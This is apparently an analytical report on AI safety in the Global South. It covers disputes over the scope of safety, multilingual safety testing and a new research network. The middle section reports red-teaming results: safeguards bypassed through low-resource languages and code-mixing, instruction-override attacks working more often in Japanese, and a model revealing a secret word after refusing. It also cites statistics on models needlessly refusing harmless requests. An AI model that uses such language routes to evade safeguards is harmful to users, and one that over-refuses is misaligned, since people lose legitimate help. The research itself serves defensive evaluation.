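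Ramlal wants Caribbean countries to have secure access to computing power, as they would want secure access to energy, because governments will not want another country to process their sensitive data. Kereopa-Yorke agreed, and warned against handing a population's "cognitive infrastructure" to a foreign power. Kraprayoon doubted that every country should build its own data centres, which might be out of date by the time they opened. He compared AI with mRNA vaccines, which a few countries developed and many used, and suggested that poorer countries could negotiate access to computers abroad. If safety includes owning the hardware, a small island state might spend most of its safety budget on chips instead of paying people to test imported systems.

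### The case for studying catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is a concern for poorer countries too. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) expect the risks of advanced AI to affect Africa disproportionately. They think African leaders have given bias more attention than other risks, although it isn't the only urgent one. The dangers they list include unparalleled manipulation, more damaging armed conflict, severe economic hardship and human extinction. Three months earlier, Okolo had written that safety discussions focus too much on speculative existential risks, so the same person can hold both concerns.

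The argument starts from the fact that the worst harms cross borders. If someone used a model to help design a dangerous virus, the virus could reach Malawi even if no one there had ever used the model. Malicious software would travel even faster. A country with few hospital beds, few security specialists and little money would find it harder to recover than a rich one. Refusing to use AI wouldn't protect it, since the attacker may be on another continent.

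Orembo's point about institutions supports this argument. If weak courts and regulators turn a small error into a serious harm, weak health systems and emergency services should make a large disaster worse. Chege made a similar point when she asked what autonomous weapons would do in regions with recurring violent conflict.

It also matters whether the damage can be repaired. A welfare office can restore a payment that it wrongly stopped, but nobody can undo a pandemic, so work on pandemics has to be done beforehand. This does not always favour prioritising catastrophic risk, because a patient's death after a bad translation cannot be undone either.

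Thigo gave the opposite view at the African roundtable. He called work on rogue models important and wanted a few scientists to continue it, but he put the chance of an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa at about nil. He argued that the existential risks for the continent are threats to democracy and social harmony, which are likely and get less attention. No African country has nuclear weapons, but his example doesn't answer the argument for catastrophic risk, which is that a disaster that starts elsewhere could still reach Africa.

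Some of the disagreement is about probability. Suppose a certain kind of AI-assisted attack has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year and would kill ten million people. The average toll is 10,000 deaths a year, enough to justify a good deal of research. If the chance is one in a million, the average falls to ten. Nobody has a long enough record of such attacks to calculate the probability, whereas a welfare office can count the families it wrongly cut off. People who distrust such guesses will prefer to work on harms they can count. Their opponents will reply that a catastrophe can be counted only after it has happened, when it is too late to prevent it.

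Critics who describe the whole subject as Western leave out the researchers in the Global South who work on these risks. ILINA runs seminars and fellowships for new researchers. According to Okolo, impactRIO in Brazil and AI Safety Colombia also do research on AI safety, and AI Safety Asia trains civil servants. Chege's Brookings essay, *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, discusses whether models that developers share with outsiders could help such researchers. With access to a model, they could examine it for faults and retrain it to behave more safely.

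### Can a definition be too wide?

If AI safety covers everything from a new virus to the emigration of engineers, the term no longer helps anyone set priorities. A government could call building a data centre a safety measure without ever testing a model.

Ramlal's proposal on brain drain is a good test of this objection. Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition covers only harms from the development or deployment of AI. That includes the income call-centre staff lose when chatbots replace them, but usually not the loss of an engineer who leaves Trinidad for a better salary. Ramlal might answer that the region needs that engineer to check the AI systems it imports. But it also needs electricity and schools to do that, and it would be odd to call all of this AI safety. So a wide definition can still exclude some things, and Ramlal's is probably too wide.

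Orembo's proposal is much narrower. Discrimination, surveillance and decisions that people can't appeal can all result directly from using an AI system, and adding them doesn't require adding brain drain.

A field can also define its scope broadly and set its priorities separately. Medicine covers both hay fever and cancer, and hospitals use rules for ranking cases to decide which patients to treat first. Advocates of a wide definition of AI safety seldom offer such rules. Segun and colleagues offer a partial one, since their plan gives priority to the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's socioeconomic effects. But it includes no way to choose between a likely harm to a few thousand of these people and an unlikely one to millions.

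### Has the field ignored present harms?

Kereopa-Yorke accused the safety movement of "ignoring present harms". The *International AI Safety Report* is a good place to check this.

The charge is unfair to the 2025 edition. According to Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, it classed bias as a malfunction, alongside loss of control. Its category of "systemic" risks included the labour market and the global divide in AI research and development. Language failures had no category of their own but would count as malfunctions. Segun and colleagues called the report the field's gold standard and used its three risk categories to organise their account of risks in Africa.

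The narrower scope of the 2026 edition gives critics a better case, although it still covers jobs and uneven AI use across countries.

Tattle, an Indian organisation that works on digital safety, describes three strands of AI safety: engineering systems to follow human values, testing them for bias and other social harms, and preventing catastrophes. Tattle therefore treats work on present harms as already part of the field. It complains that most of the literature comes from the Global North, concentrates on English and rests on the assumption that safety means the same thing everywhere.

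Orembo's claim is harder to rebut than Kereopa-Yorke's, because it is about what safety bodies measure. A report can have a good chapter on inequality while the institutes spend their time testing for cyberattacks. It is too strong to say that the field as a whole ignores such risks, but it may well be accurate to say that the institutes rarely test for them.

### Do the two agendas compete?

Critics often assume that assigning researchers and money to future catastrophes leaves fewer for present harms. This must be true in some cases. If the African Union founded a regional safety institute with ten staff, it couldn't begin by testing both biological risks and welfare systems in fifty-four countries. Time at a summit is limited in the same way.

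An institute can shift money from one risk to another more easily than it can shift specialists. It needs biologists and secure facilities to find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, but lawyers, caseworkers and people who can interview families to find out why a welfare system cuts off the wrong ones. Dismissing the biologists would free their salaries, but the institute would still have to find people with the skills to study the welfare system.

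Some projects serve both agendas. Jonathan Shock, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town, told the African roundtable that a single person can now build an AI agent to run a disinformation campaign. Studying that risk involves asking both what models can do and whether a particular country's voters and media can withstand such a campaign. Online scams raise similar questions. Safeguards that fail in Zulu also matter to both agendas, because the same fault could mislead an ordinary user and help a terrorist.

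The two groups also share members. Wiaterek and Abungu, who warn of catastrophic risks to Africa, are two of the twenty-five people who wrote Segun and colleagues' paper, which discusses surveillance cameras and election bots. Both groups want a regional body in Africa that could study both kinds of risk. These researchers evidently don't think they have to choose between the two, though they still have to divide their time.

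In Africa, the rush to adopt AI may hinder both agendas more than they hinder each other. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) studied speeches, official statements and national strategies and found that African governments pay close attention to AI's opportunities but comparatively little to its safety. Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) try to persuade such governments that spending on safety supports development.

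None of these critics shows that funders moved money or staff from research on present harms to research on catastrophic ones. The two probably compete inside small institutions and on crowded agendas, but the evidence does not support the claim that research on catastrophes is the main reason so few people study deployment harms in Africa.

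## Do safety measures work as well outside English?

Safety measures often work less well in other languages than in English. The gap is easiest to find in small open models, which anyone can download and run, and in languages with little digital text, such as Yoruba. Some of the most capable recent models show almost no gap, though mostly in widely spoken languages.

### How a model learns to refuse

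A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. This teaches it about many subjects, including dangerous ones such as poisons, but does not teach it to refuse dangerous requests reliably. Developers then train it to refuse them, using ratings of its answers and examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. Many also add a guardrail model, a separate program that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe.

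Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* that most of this later training is in English and a few other well-resourced languages. Developers hope the model learns something general about harm that carries over to Hausa or Twi, but it may instead learn to react to English words and phrasing.

Models are also trained on less text of any kind in low-resource languages, so they understand requests in those languages less well. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) gives two further reasons. Early tokenizers, the programs that split text into the pieces a model reads, handled the world's varied scripts and word forms badly. Developers also tended to add other languages late, through extra training. Code-mixing, the use of two languages in one sentence, makes the problem worse because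 the sentence may not resemble either the English safety examples or ordinary text in the other language. Many people in India speak and type this way every day.

Oppong and colleagues looked for the refusal signal inside models with seven to eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Models of this size are small by current standards. At each of its layers, a model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones, which gave them an English "refusal direction", *r*(English). They did the same in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and calculated how much of the English signal remained:

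retained share = 100 × [*r*(other language) · *r*(English)] / [*r*(English) · *r*(English)]

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A value of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in another language stand out along the English direction as strongly as English ones do, and zero would mean that they don't stand out along it at all. Across three models and four languages, eleven of the twelve combinations were below 10%, six of them negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%.

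A model with a weak refusal signal may still detect the harm in a prompt. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that a model's internal state still showed whether a prompt in a lower-resource language was harmful, even where the model usually answered it. Adding a signal taken from high-resource languages restored refusals in Qwen2.5-7B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a compatible finding in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages: the internal direction that marks harm is almost unrelated to the one that produces a refusal. A model could therefore detect harm in Bengali but lack the learned link from detection to refusal. If this is right, developers may be able to repair the link without teaching the model about harm again in every language.

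### Harmful answers, needless refusals and misunderstandings

A model can fail in another language by giving a harmful answer that it would refuse to give in English. It can also refuse a harmless request, such as a farmer's question about storing pesticide, or misinterpret the request and give an irrelevant, garbled or dangerously wrong reply.

At the New Delhi launch, Rachel Sibande, who works on AI for Africa at the Gates Foundation, described how a model could misunderstand a user, according to Digital Watch's transcript. A pregnant woman in Malawi tells an advice service that her waters have broken, which should send her to a health facility. Translated literally into English, her words mean that she has thrown away water. A model that doesn't know the expression could miss the emergency. Sibande cited no case of a system making this mistake. More refusal training wouldn't help, since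 the woman hasn't asked for anything a model should refuse.

A model can also appear safe because it misunderstands requests. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Aya 101's rate of harmful answers was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but this was because it understood Yoruba poorly, scoring only 0.28 out of 1 for comprehension. Speech models have the same problem. In *RedVox* (2026), GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, but 9.9% of its responses were safe only because it had misunderstood the request.

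*TukaBench* (2026) gave models harmless prompts in English and six African languages, and they often refused close to half. This happened in English too, so needless refusal isn't mainly a language gap, but the share of off-target or incoherent answers was higher in the African languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers open models in 59 languages, shows that frequent refusals can make a model look better than it is. GPT-OSS-20B almost never gave a harmful answer on one of the paper's test sets, but it refused 32% to 45% of harmless requests. Qwen3.5-27B gave few harmful answers on another set without refusing as much, so developers can sometimes limit harmful answers without causing more needless refusals.

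### Measurements of the gap

*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reviews four studies from 2025. All three researchers co-wrote each of those studies, so the review summarizes one group's work and is not an independent check on it.

One of the four studies tested open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families on 3,150 harmful or borderline prompts in ten languages, from English and Chinese to Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The models gave unsafe answers far more often in low-resource languages and in non-Latin scripts.

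In the code-mixing study, harmful requests succeeded about 9% of the time in plain English and about 69% of the time in code-mixed paraphrases, with rates above 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. These rates apply to attempts to get harmful material, not to ordinary code-mixed conversations. The researchers also found the same weakness in text that users had mixed naturally.

Another study covered eleven cultures and eleven areas of life, including migration, religion and corruption. Small and medium-sized models that looked safe on standard toxicity scores still gave answers that local annotators judged insensitive or harmful. These findings depend more on judgement than a test for poison recipes does, since people from the same culture may disagree about what is insensitive.

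The fourth study looked at corrections to a model's factual knowledge in eight languages. Edits made in English often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A developer could therefore correct a medical error in English while Tamil speakers still received the wrong information.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) also measured harmful answers, using 75 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B in English and five other languages. The table lists its results alongside those for Yoruba and Pidgin and for speech models. The tests used different prompts and scoring, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

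| Test | Model | Language | Harmful answers compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Translational Note* | Llama 3.1 8B | Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog combined | Up from 0% to 9.3% |
| *Red-Teaming* | GPT-4o Mini | Yoruba | Up from 18% to 41% |
| *Red-Teaming* | Llama 3.3 70B | Pidgin | Up 15 points |
| *Red-Teaming* | Qwen3 32B | Pidgin | Up 15 points |
| *Red-Teaming* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yoruba | Down 7 points |
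| *Red-Teaming* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pidgin | Down 1 point |
| *RedVox* | Average of speech models | All languages except English | Up from 5.1% to 10.0% |

Some of these counts are small. Five of the 75 Tagalog answers were unsafe, and a model with a true failure rate of 4% in English could still give no unsafe answers to 75 requests. The combined result for the five languages, 35 unsafe answers out of 375, is much less likely to be due to chance.

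Two tests of the same model can give opposite results. In *A Translational Note*, Llama 3.1 8B gave more unsafe answers in Yoruba than in English. In *Red-Teaming*, its rate of unsafe answers was 23 percentage points lower in Yoruba because it understood the language poorly. Models can also be less safe in languages spoken in wealthier countries. In *RedVox*, the open speech model Voxtral gave unsafe answers up to 28% of the time in Spanish and French, 15 percentage points more than in English.

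Guardrail models may do worse than the models they protect. For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built about 2,000 prompts for each of ten African languages, half safe and half unsafe. They scored the guardrails with F1, which penalises both missed harms and false alarms and is 100% when every prompt is sorted correctly. Nearly half of the guardrails scored 53.1% or less, while random guessing would score about 50%.

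### The institutes' joint tests

The institutes' network has published three joint tests. A pilot in November 2024 showed that testing across languages was feasible but that the institutes needed to agree on methods, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute.

The next test, in February 2025, is the most useful on language because native speakers checked the answers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. The native speakers then judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

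On average, 85.1% of answers were acceptable for one model and 73.7% for the other. Results in the other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but within about 10% to 15% of it. Mandarin and Japanese fell behind English, as did Kiswahili. On privacy, English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

In a test run by Japan's institute, attempts to override a model's instructions worked more often in Japanese than in English, a weakness the averages had obscured. They succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English on one model, and 33% in Japanese and 23% in English on the other.

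The two models' Kiswahili results differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category. A Kenyan hospital's choice of model could therefore matter more than its choice of language. Kenya's institute, which wrote the Kiswahili section, found replies that mixed in English, repeated the question or answered a different one. In some cases, the model refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed it.

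In July 2025 the institutes tested agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 156 tasks in each of nine languages, dealing with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks. The two models tested passed only about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but this was true of only one of the models, and there was no consistent pattern across kinds of task.

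This is weaker evidence about safeguards than the February test. An agent could fail a task by doing something harmful, refusing a harmless job or, in some cases, being unable to use the tools, and the pass rate doesn't separate these failures. A difference of two percentage points would also be only about three tasks. The institutes seem to have published no joint test since then, according to the review of the series in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

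### How an average can hide the gap

Suppose, in an invented example, that 95% of a model's use is in English and 5% is in another language. It gives unsafe answers 1% of the time in English and 12% of the time in the other language. The average is:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 12% = 0.95% + 0.60% = 1.55%

If the developer's limit is 2%, the model passes. Yet people who use the other language are twelve times as likely to get an unsafe answer. They receive 39% of all unsafe answers while accounting for only 5% of use. Their rate could rise to 21% before the average reached the limit.

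A separate limit for each language would expose the problem, but testers would need enough prompts in each one. To be reasonably confident that a model answers unsafely less than 2% of the time in a given language, a tester would need to run about 150 typical prompts and get no unsafe answers.

Having speakers check a model's answers quickly becomes expensive as languages are added. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub said at the New Delhi launch that Africa has over 2,000 documented languages, and that Masakhane is building good datasets for 50 of them. At 150 answers per language, testing all 2,000 would mean checking 300,000 answers for each model. Even a test in Kiswahili may not cover all its speakers because, as Chair pointed out, people in Nairobi and Mombasa speak very differently.

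### Weaknesses of the evidence

Most test sets are written in English and then translated. A poor translation can turn a dangerous request into a harmless or meaningless one, which makes the model look safer or more confused than it is. *A Translational Note* used machine translation. Azime and colleagues had native speakers check that each scenario was plausible for their country, label the prompts and review the translations. But an American model, Grok 3, had written the scenarios and prompts in English, so even this African test set reflects the information about Africa in Grok's training data.

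Even a well-translated test prompt can fail as a test because of local law. Canada's institute judged Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to test copyright violations concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada, so helping with the request was not wrong there.

Critics often suspect that translated tests understate the danger because they miss local idioms and grievances, but the evidence is mixed. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, adapting prompts to local settings made one of four leading open models give more harmful answers in all eight languages shown. The other three gave fewer in most languages. These mixed results are one reason to compare translated tests with those that communities write themselves.

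AI judges are a more serious weakness. Reading thousands of answers is slow, so researchers often have another model score them, but that model may also be poor in the language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) warns that such judges often overestimate performance in low-resource languages, where researchers are most tempted to use them because human experts are scarcest.

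In the February 2025 test, the judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful details. For French, the disagreement was 8.3%, so the judge was too inaccurate to measure the gap between French and English, which was only about 1%. On the agent tasks, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% across the two judges and was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

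The same problem affects smaller studies. *A Translational Note* reports a 24% unsafe rate for Yoruba in one group of requests, but that figure rests on six answers that no Yoruba speaker had checked. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) had a native speaker check a sample of the judge's decisions, an improvement that takes little work. Human checks aren't perfect either, since Korean reviewers in the February test disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their minds.

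*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) compares the probabilities a model assigns to several fixed responses, so poor grammar can't be mistaken for bad behaviour. The drawback is that this method doesn't test the written answers that chatbot users receive.

Finally, the results age quickly. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, first appeared on 10 February 2025, but Vij and colleagues' full account is from 2026. By then, developers had released newer models than Gemma 2, so the figures are a poor guide to the models people use now.

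### Is the gap narrowing?

In late 2023, Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time using languages other than English. *A Translational Note* suggests that its much lower figure of 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B is consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. But the models come from different companies and the tests differed, so this comparison can't show how much any developer has improved.

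The better evidence comes from giving newer and older models the same test. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored fourteen models on 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores in all four. Seven models scored lower across the four languages than in English alone, three scored slightly higher, and two others scored the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four languages, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three.

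A perfect score is good news, but the prompts may be too easy to reveal a gap that harder ones would. *RedVox* still supports the general pattern, because the commercial speech models it tested gave unsafe answers at most 3.1% of the time and open models accounted for most of the language gap.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on national security risks and found the gap reversed, with answers generally less harmful in Korean than in English. When the requests were direct and undisguised, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were less safe. Korean is also a well-resourced language, so this is little evidence about Twi or Wolof.

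The gap has therefore probably narrowed for the best closed models in major languages. It is much less clear that it has narrowed for African languages or for small models, which people often use where computing power is scarce. To find out, researchers would need to run the same prompts on each new model and have native speakers check the answers. The companies' New Delhi promise on multilingual evaluation might encourage this testing.

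Developers of small models can reduce the gap. Banerjee and colleagues report that adjusting about 3% of a model's parameters made it safer in all ten languages tested without harming its general abilities. They also report that another method recovered about 80% of the safety lost to code-mixing. Azime and colleagues used their African data to train guardrails that performed about as well as models up to thirty times larger.

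## What is the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI?

Tests of this kind need people who speak the language and know the place where the model will be used. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI aims to organise them. It has fifteen members, mostly research institutes and civil society groups in Africa, Asia and Latin America. They plan to study how AI systems affect people in ordinary use, and to press companies, governments and the United Nations to act on the results.

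### How it began

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI was launched in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, at a session billed as the launch of the Global South AI Safety Research Network. Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab in India, used the "Trustworthy AI" name when she opened the session, and members have used it since. A third wording, "Global South Research Network on AI Safety", is most likely a variant of the session's title and not the name of a separate body. Nobody at the launch explained why "safety" had been changed to "trustworthy".

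Abhishek Singh, who leads the Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, told the audience that he and his team had started discussing the idea with Aneja a few months before, according to Digital Watch's transcript. He said that reports had already identified the risks of frontier models, but that few institutions had the tools to test for them, especially in India's 22 official languages. The existing expertise was at places like Britain's AI Security Institute, Microsoft Research and the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. Singh hoped the Network would open up these institutions' tools and studies to other countries and become "a global utility".

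His team was also negotiating with AI companies at the time. Those negotiations produced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, the two voluntary promises on usage data and multilingual evaluation. India's technology minister announced them at the opening of the summit, according to Digital Watch's *Global South at the heart of India AI plan* (2026). Singh wanted the Network to help carry them out, for example by working out how companies would share their data.

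The founders described the Network differently. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras recalled that in their first conversations they planned for it to be one node in the institutes' network, representing voices that the other members did not hear. Aneja put more weight on gathering evidence and on "collective advocacy". One group could do all of this, but it would need rather different rules for providing governments with a shared toolbox than for running a campaign aimed partly at them.

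### Who belongs to it and who runs it

The Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) names all fifteen members. The five founding partners have an asterisk in this table:

| Main base | Members |
|---|---|
| India | Digital Futures Lab\*; the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras\*; International Innovation Corps\*, a University of Chicago programme; Karya, which pays people in India to produce language data; GxD Hub, which works on gender and technology |
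| Africa | Global Center on AI Governance\*; the AI Initiative at the University of Pretoria; Masakhane African Languages Hub |
| Latin America | ITS Rio\*, the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro; Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group |
| Malaysia | Khazanah Research Institute |
| United States or international | The Collective Intelligence Project; ROOST, which makes open-source safety tools; AI Commons; Cognizant AI Lab, part of an IT services company |

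The Global Center describes the members as coming from Africa, India and Latin America. This omits the Malaysian institute and, more importantly for a network named after the Global South, the American members. About a quarter of the members are based outside those three areas or have no clear regional home. India has as many members as Africa and Latin America together.

Much less is public about how the Network makes decisions. Aneja said that India's AI safety institute would sit on the steering committee. (The machine-made transcript has "the Indian AC", plainly an error for "AISI", the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute.) She also hoped to work with Kenya's government but did not offer it a seat. The Network has a scientific council too, and Ravindran was the only member she named. She did not say how many people would sit on either body, who would choose them or whether the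 safety institute would have a vote.

The network also plans regional hubs, though Aneja gave no locations. These hubs could correct its tilt towards India if they chose their own projects rather than only carrying out work designed there.

It is also unclear who funds the Network. The Global Center's report lists its own funders but none for the Network. When Aneja asked Ravindran about investment in safety, he said there was not enough money. He also worried about how many such networks the Gates Foundation would want to fund, which suggests that the founders had at least considered asking it for money.

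### Aneja's case for the Network

Aneja began with how quickly hospitals, schools, courts and ministries in the Global South are adopting AI. Institutions there are often weak and many people have little education, so she sees large risks as well as large benefits. Many of the countries are unlikely to have their own safety institute soon, and the people who write tests and standards could keep missing their concerns. Independent civil society organisations could fill part of this gap. They work close to where people use AI, so they can find risks that laboratory tests miss, and their evidence could correct others' benchmarks and standards.

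She is right about the institutes. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance at the National Law University in Delhi, maps existing and planned institutes in eleven jurisdictions. Only India, Brazil and Kenya are in the Global South on the strict count, and the broad count adds China and Singapore. Even if the map missed several, well over a hundred countries would have no institute, existing or planned.

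Yet this argument is weakest in the countries where the Network is best represented. India, where five members are based, already has a safety institute. In Brazil, ITS Rio has itself proposed one. In *Announcing the AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*, Bottino invites other countries to collaborate on similar models. Malawi or Bolivia would need a substitute for an institute more, but the Network has no members in either country.

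The claim that local groups see what laboratories miss is harder to judge. Some harms only develop through use. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said she uses an AI companion as her therapist, and asked how anyone would notice if she became too dependent on it. Thigo, Kenya's envoy, said that Kenyans often turn to one widely used model for companionship or emotional support. A benchmark that scores single answers would not detect dependence, and someone who follows a group of users over several months is much more likely to spot it than someone who tests the model before release. But a laboratory could follow users too, and people in rich countries also become attached to chatbots.

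Masakhane's Chenai Chair gave another example. People bought small tracking tags to find lost luggage, but others hid the tags in women's and children's bags to stalk them. Chair thought consultation might have prevented this. The tags aren't AI, and stalkers have also used them in the United States. Her example is a good argument for consulting women before selling such a product, but not for consulting women in the Global South in particular, since women in Ohio could have given the same warning.

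Cognizant's Amir Banifatemi said that active civil society groups and working legal systems in the Global North let developers learn fairly quickly when something has gone wrong. Most countries of the Global South lack this feedback, he said, so developers find out late and harm builds up in the meantime. A network that collected incident reports could provide some of that feedback, even if its members had no special insight into AI.

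The feedback would still have to reach someone with a reason to act on it. Banifatemi also said that companies face no penalty for being unsafe and do not include safety in their financial planning. If he is right, Aneja's "corrective signals" will work best on organisations that already want to improve. Her partial answer is public procurement. If a ministry won't buy a system until it passes a local test, the supplier has a reason to care about the result.

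### What Thigo asked it to deliver

Thigo welcomed the Network as "timely but also late" and then gave it a list of requests. By late May 2026, the Network had at least a plan for most of them:

| Request | Response by late May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regional nodes, since Africa alone has 54 countries | Hubs planned |
| Multilingual benchmark data sets | One of the Network's first five projects |
| A yearly red-teaming exercise | Not among the five projects |
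| A Global South AI Safety Report with a broad definition of safety | Announced in May 2026 |
| A place in the UN process | A written submission to the Global Dialogue; Ravindran also sits on the UN scientific panel |
| Results that matter to citizens | Work on public procurement planned |

The list doesn't include computing power, another of the gaps Thigo had named. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, came closest to addressing it. She said Microsoft would invest $50 billion in infrastructure across the Global South by the end of the decade, and that large-scale evaluation would need such infrastructure. But she did not set aside any computing time for the Network.

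The missing red-teaming exercise also matters, because a yearly one would build a skill that Thigo found lacking and give the Network a regular result to publish. It would also be fairly cheap, at least if the testers used publicly available models.

### The Global South AI Safety Report

The largest project came three months after the launch. In May 2026, Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026), an edition of its newsletter, announced a Global South AI Safety Report on the Network's behalf. It has five aims:

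1. Examine how AI is spreading across the Global South.
2. Identify and categorise harms that depend on local context.
3. Assess where existing safety frameworks fall short.
4. Define what infrastructure meaningful AI safety would need.
5. Turn the findings into targeted advocacy at the global level.

Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate are the co-chairs. Bali specializes in language technology and has spent much of her career at Microsoft Research India. Marivate is a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria and helped found Masakhane, a community of researchers who work on African languages. An advisory panel drawn from research, policy and civil society supports them. Digital Futures Lab hopes to publish the first edition before the Swiss summit in June 2027, which gives the team about thirteen months.

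The first two aims could help show how often deployment harms occur, which Orembo's argument left open. Calculating a rate requires the number of people harmed and the number exposed. A study of how AI is spreading could supply the number exposed, but the plan for harms is only to "identify and categorise" them, which would produce a list of types without showing which are common. The report would be far more useful if it included case counts for even two or three systems in a few countries.

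Counting victims will be hard because incident databases cover Africa so poorly. One of the network's founders, the Global Center on AI Governance, has relevant experience. It recruited more than 150 researchers for the second edition of its Global Index on Responsible AI, and they collected over 100,000 data points on how countries govern AI. Laws and policies are much easier to find than victims because governments publish them, but the same researchers could look for court cases, complaints and local news reports.

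The advocacy aim is a bigger worry. The *International AI Safety Report* summarises evidence and leaves policy recommendations to others. The Network plans to summarise evidence and make recommendations, and its third aim assumes that existing frameworks fall short. Authors who need a strong case for a summit will be tempted to pick the worst examples. They can still be right, and plenty of good research starts from a conviction that something is wrong. But readers would have more reason to trust the Network's report if the Network set out in advance how it would search for cases and included systems that worked well.

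### What the Network promised and what it had done

Aneja promised five projects within a year of the launch:

- The Collective Intelligence Project and Karya are to build benchmarks for AI in several languages.
- GxD Hub and the Global Center on AI Governance are to classify gender-related harms, so that people can report them in a consistent way.
- The Network is to support governments that buy AI systems.
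- ITS Rio is to work on methods of evaluation, with the effects of AI on labour markets as a test case.
- The Network is to examine whether generative AI tools help doctors and other health workers.

Several speakers also made offers. Sibande said the Gates Foundation would make safety evaluation a standard part of deployment, instead of waiting for problems to emerge. Chair offered the results of Masakhane's benchmarking work for 2026. Banifatemi said Cognizant's laboratories in Bangalore and San Francisco were working on incident reporting, and he hoped to share open-source evaluation tools with the partners.

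By the end of May, the Network had sent its submission to the UN and appointed the co-chairs and advisers for its report. Digital Futures Lab's newsletter for that month did not announce a finished benchmark, classification or buying guide. This is not a serious failing after three months, since the year Aneja gave herself runs until February 2027 and a careful benchmark in several languages could easily take that long.

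Some of the work also overlaps with members' existing projects. The Global Center on AI Governance and the University of Cape Town lead an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which is already developing a classification and registers of gendered AI harms with community organisations. The Network's gender project sounds very similar. If the Global Center publishes a classification in 2027, it could count as a result of the African Hub, the Network or both. The same goes for Masakhane's benchmarks, which it had planned for that year anyway.

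Ravindran usefully suggested that the Network choose problems that researchers can solve only by working across borders, rather than ones that each group would solve at home and then repeat with a partner elsewhere. For example, a study comparing how one company's health chatbot behaves in India, South Africa and Brazil needs a Brazilian partner, but a Hindi benchmark doesn't. By this standard, the gender classification and the health study are more promising than separate benchmarks for separate languages.

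### Is it independent?

The Network has closer ties to governments and companies than some descriptions of it suggest. The Global Center calls it "civil society-led", and Aneja promised an "independent evidence base".

India's government helped conceive the Network, offered it "all necessary support" and is to have a seat on its steering committee through the safety institute. Singh did not say whether the support would be money, data or introductions. IIT Madras, home to one of the founders, is also a public institution. Singh said the government's primary objective was to spread the use of AI, though responsibly, so his ministry has a stake in how Indian AI projects look to the rest of the world.

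The conflict would become real if the health project found that a government-backed chatbot gave dangerous advice to nurses in Bihar. The safety institute's representative would be helping to oversee a study that embarrassed the institute's own ministry. One member can't block publication if the others insist on it, but researchers who rely on the government's goodwill may soften a finding before it reaches the committee.

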